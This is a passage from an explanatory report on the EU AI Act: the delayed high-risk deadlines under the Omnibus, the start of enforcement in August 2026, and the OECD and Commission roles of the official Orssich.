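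| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI for sexual images without consent and child abuse material | Not in the Act | December 2026 |

The delay affects the rules that Orssich called the core of the Act. The Commission mainly justified it by saying that the technical standards were not ready. Companies would have had to meet broad requirements like those in Article 10 without the standards that were supposed to explain them. The delay therefore suggests a problem with the timetable more than with the requirements, although companies had also been lobbying for lighter rules.

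The Omnibus loosened the Act but also added a ninth ban, which covers, among other things, "nudification" apps that generate naked images of real people without their consent. No source connects Orssich with drafting or negotiating the Omnibus.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office and the national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August*, a Commission notice published on the Dutch political information service 1848. The transparency duties for chatbots, deepfakes and other AI-generated content started the same day.

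The duties for general-purpose models had already applied for a year, but the AI Office had no power to punish developers who ignored them. Before that changed, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of digital policy, said developers would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models, Agence Europe reported. Under the Act, the Commission can now also order a developer to correct a problem or withdraw a model from the market, and can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

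The authorities cannot yet enforce the requirements for high-risk systems. An employer's recruitment software still has to comply with data protection and anti-discrimination law, but until December 2027 nobody can penalize its developer for failing to meet the Act's standards on training data or human oversight.

### Her work at the OECD and her current post

Orssich's OECD profile lists her as a member of two expert groups, one on AI incidents and one on AI risk and accountability. The OECD is an organization of mostly wealthy democracies that sets voluntary international standards. The incidents group works on common definitions and a common way of reporting harm from AI, so that countries can compare cases. The risk and accountability group compares methods for managing AI risks. The Act also deals with both subjects, requiring companies to manage risks and report serious incidents.

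Definitions agreed at the OECD can strongly influence EU law. The Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's, which Bryson praises. She recounts that an earlier OECD group spent eleven of its twelve months arguing about how to define AI. Orssich's undated profile does not describe her contributions to either group.

The latest dated record of Orssich's job is the Trier institute's August 2025 page for the volume by Raue and colleagues, which lists her as head of sector for AI policy in DG CONNECT. In the book's introduction, Antje von Ungern-Sternberg places her at the AI Office, which is part of DG CONNECT, and describes her as "now responsible for the Commission's implementation" of the Act. That description is too broad if taken literally. Agence Europe reported that when the office opened in 2024, Lucilla Sioli took charge of it and Kilian Gross of its regulatory unit.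 Orssich probably worked on implementation at a level below them.

It is unclear which unit her sector belongs to. Her title would fit the unit for AI innovation and policy coordination, but work on implementation would fit Gross's unit for regulation and compliance. No dated record from 2026 confirms that she still holds the post. Her last documented talk was in Trier, and she has made no known public statement about the Omnibus.
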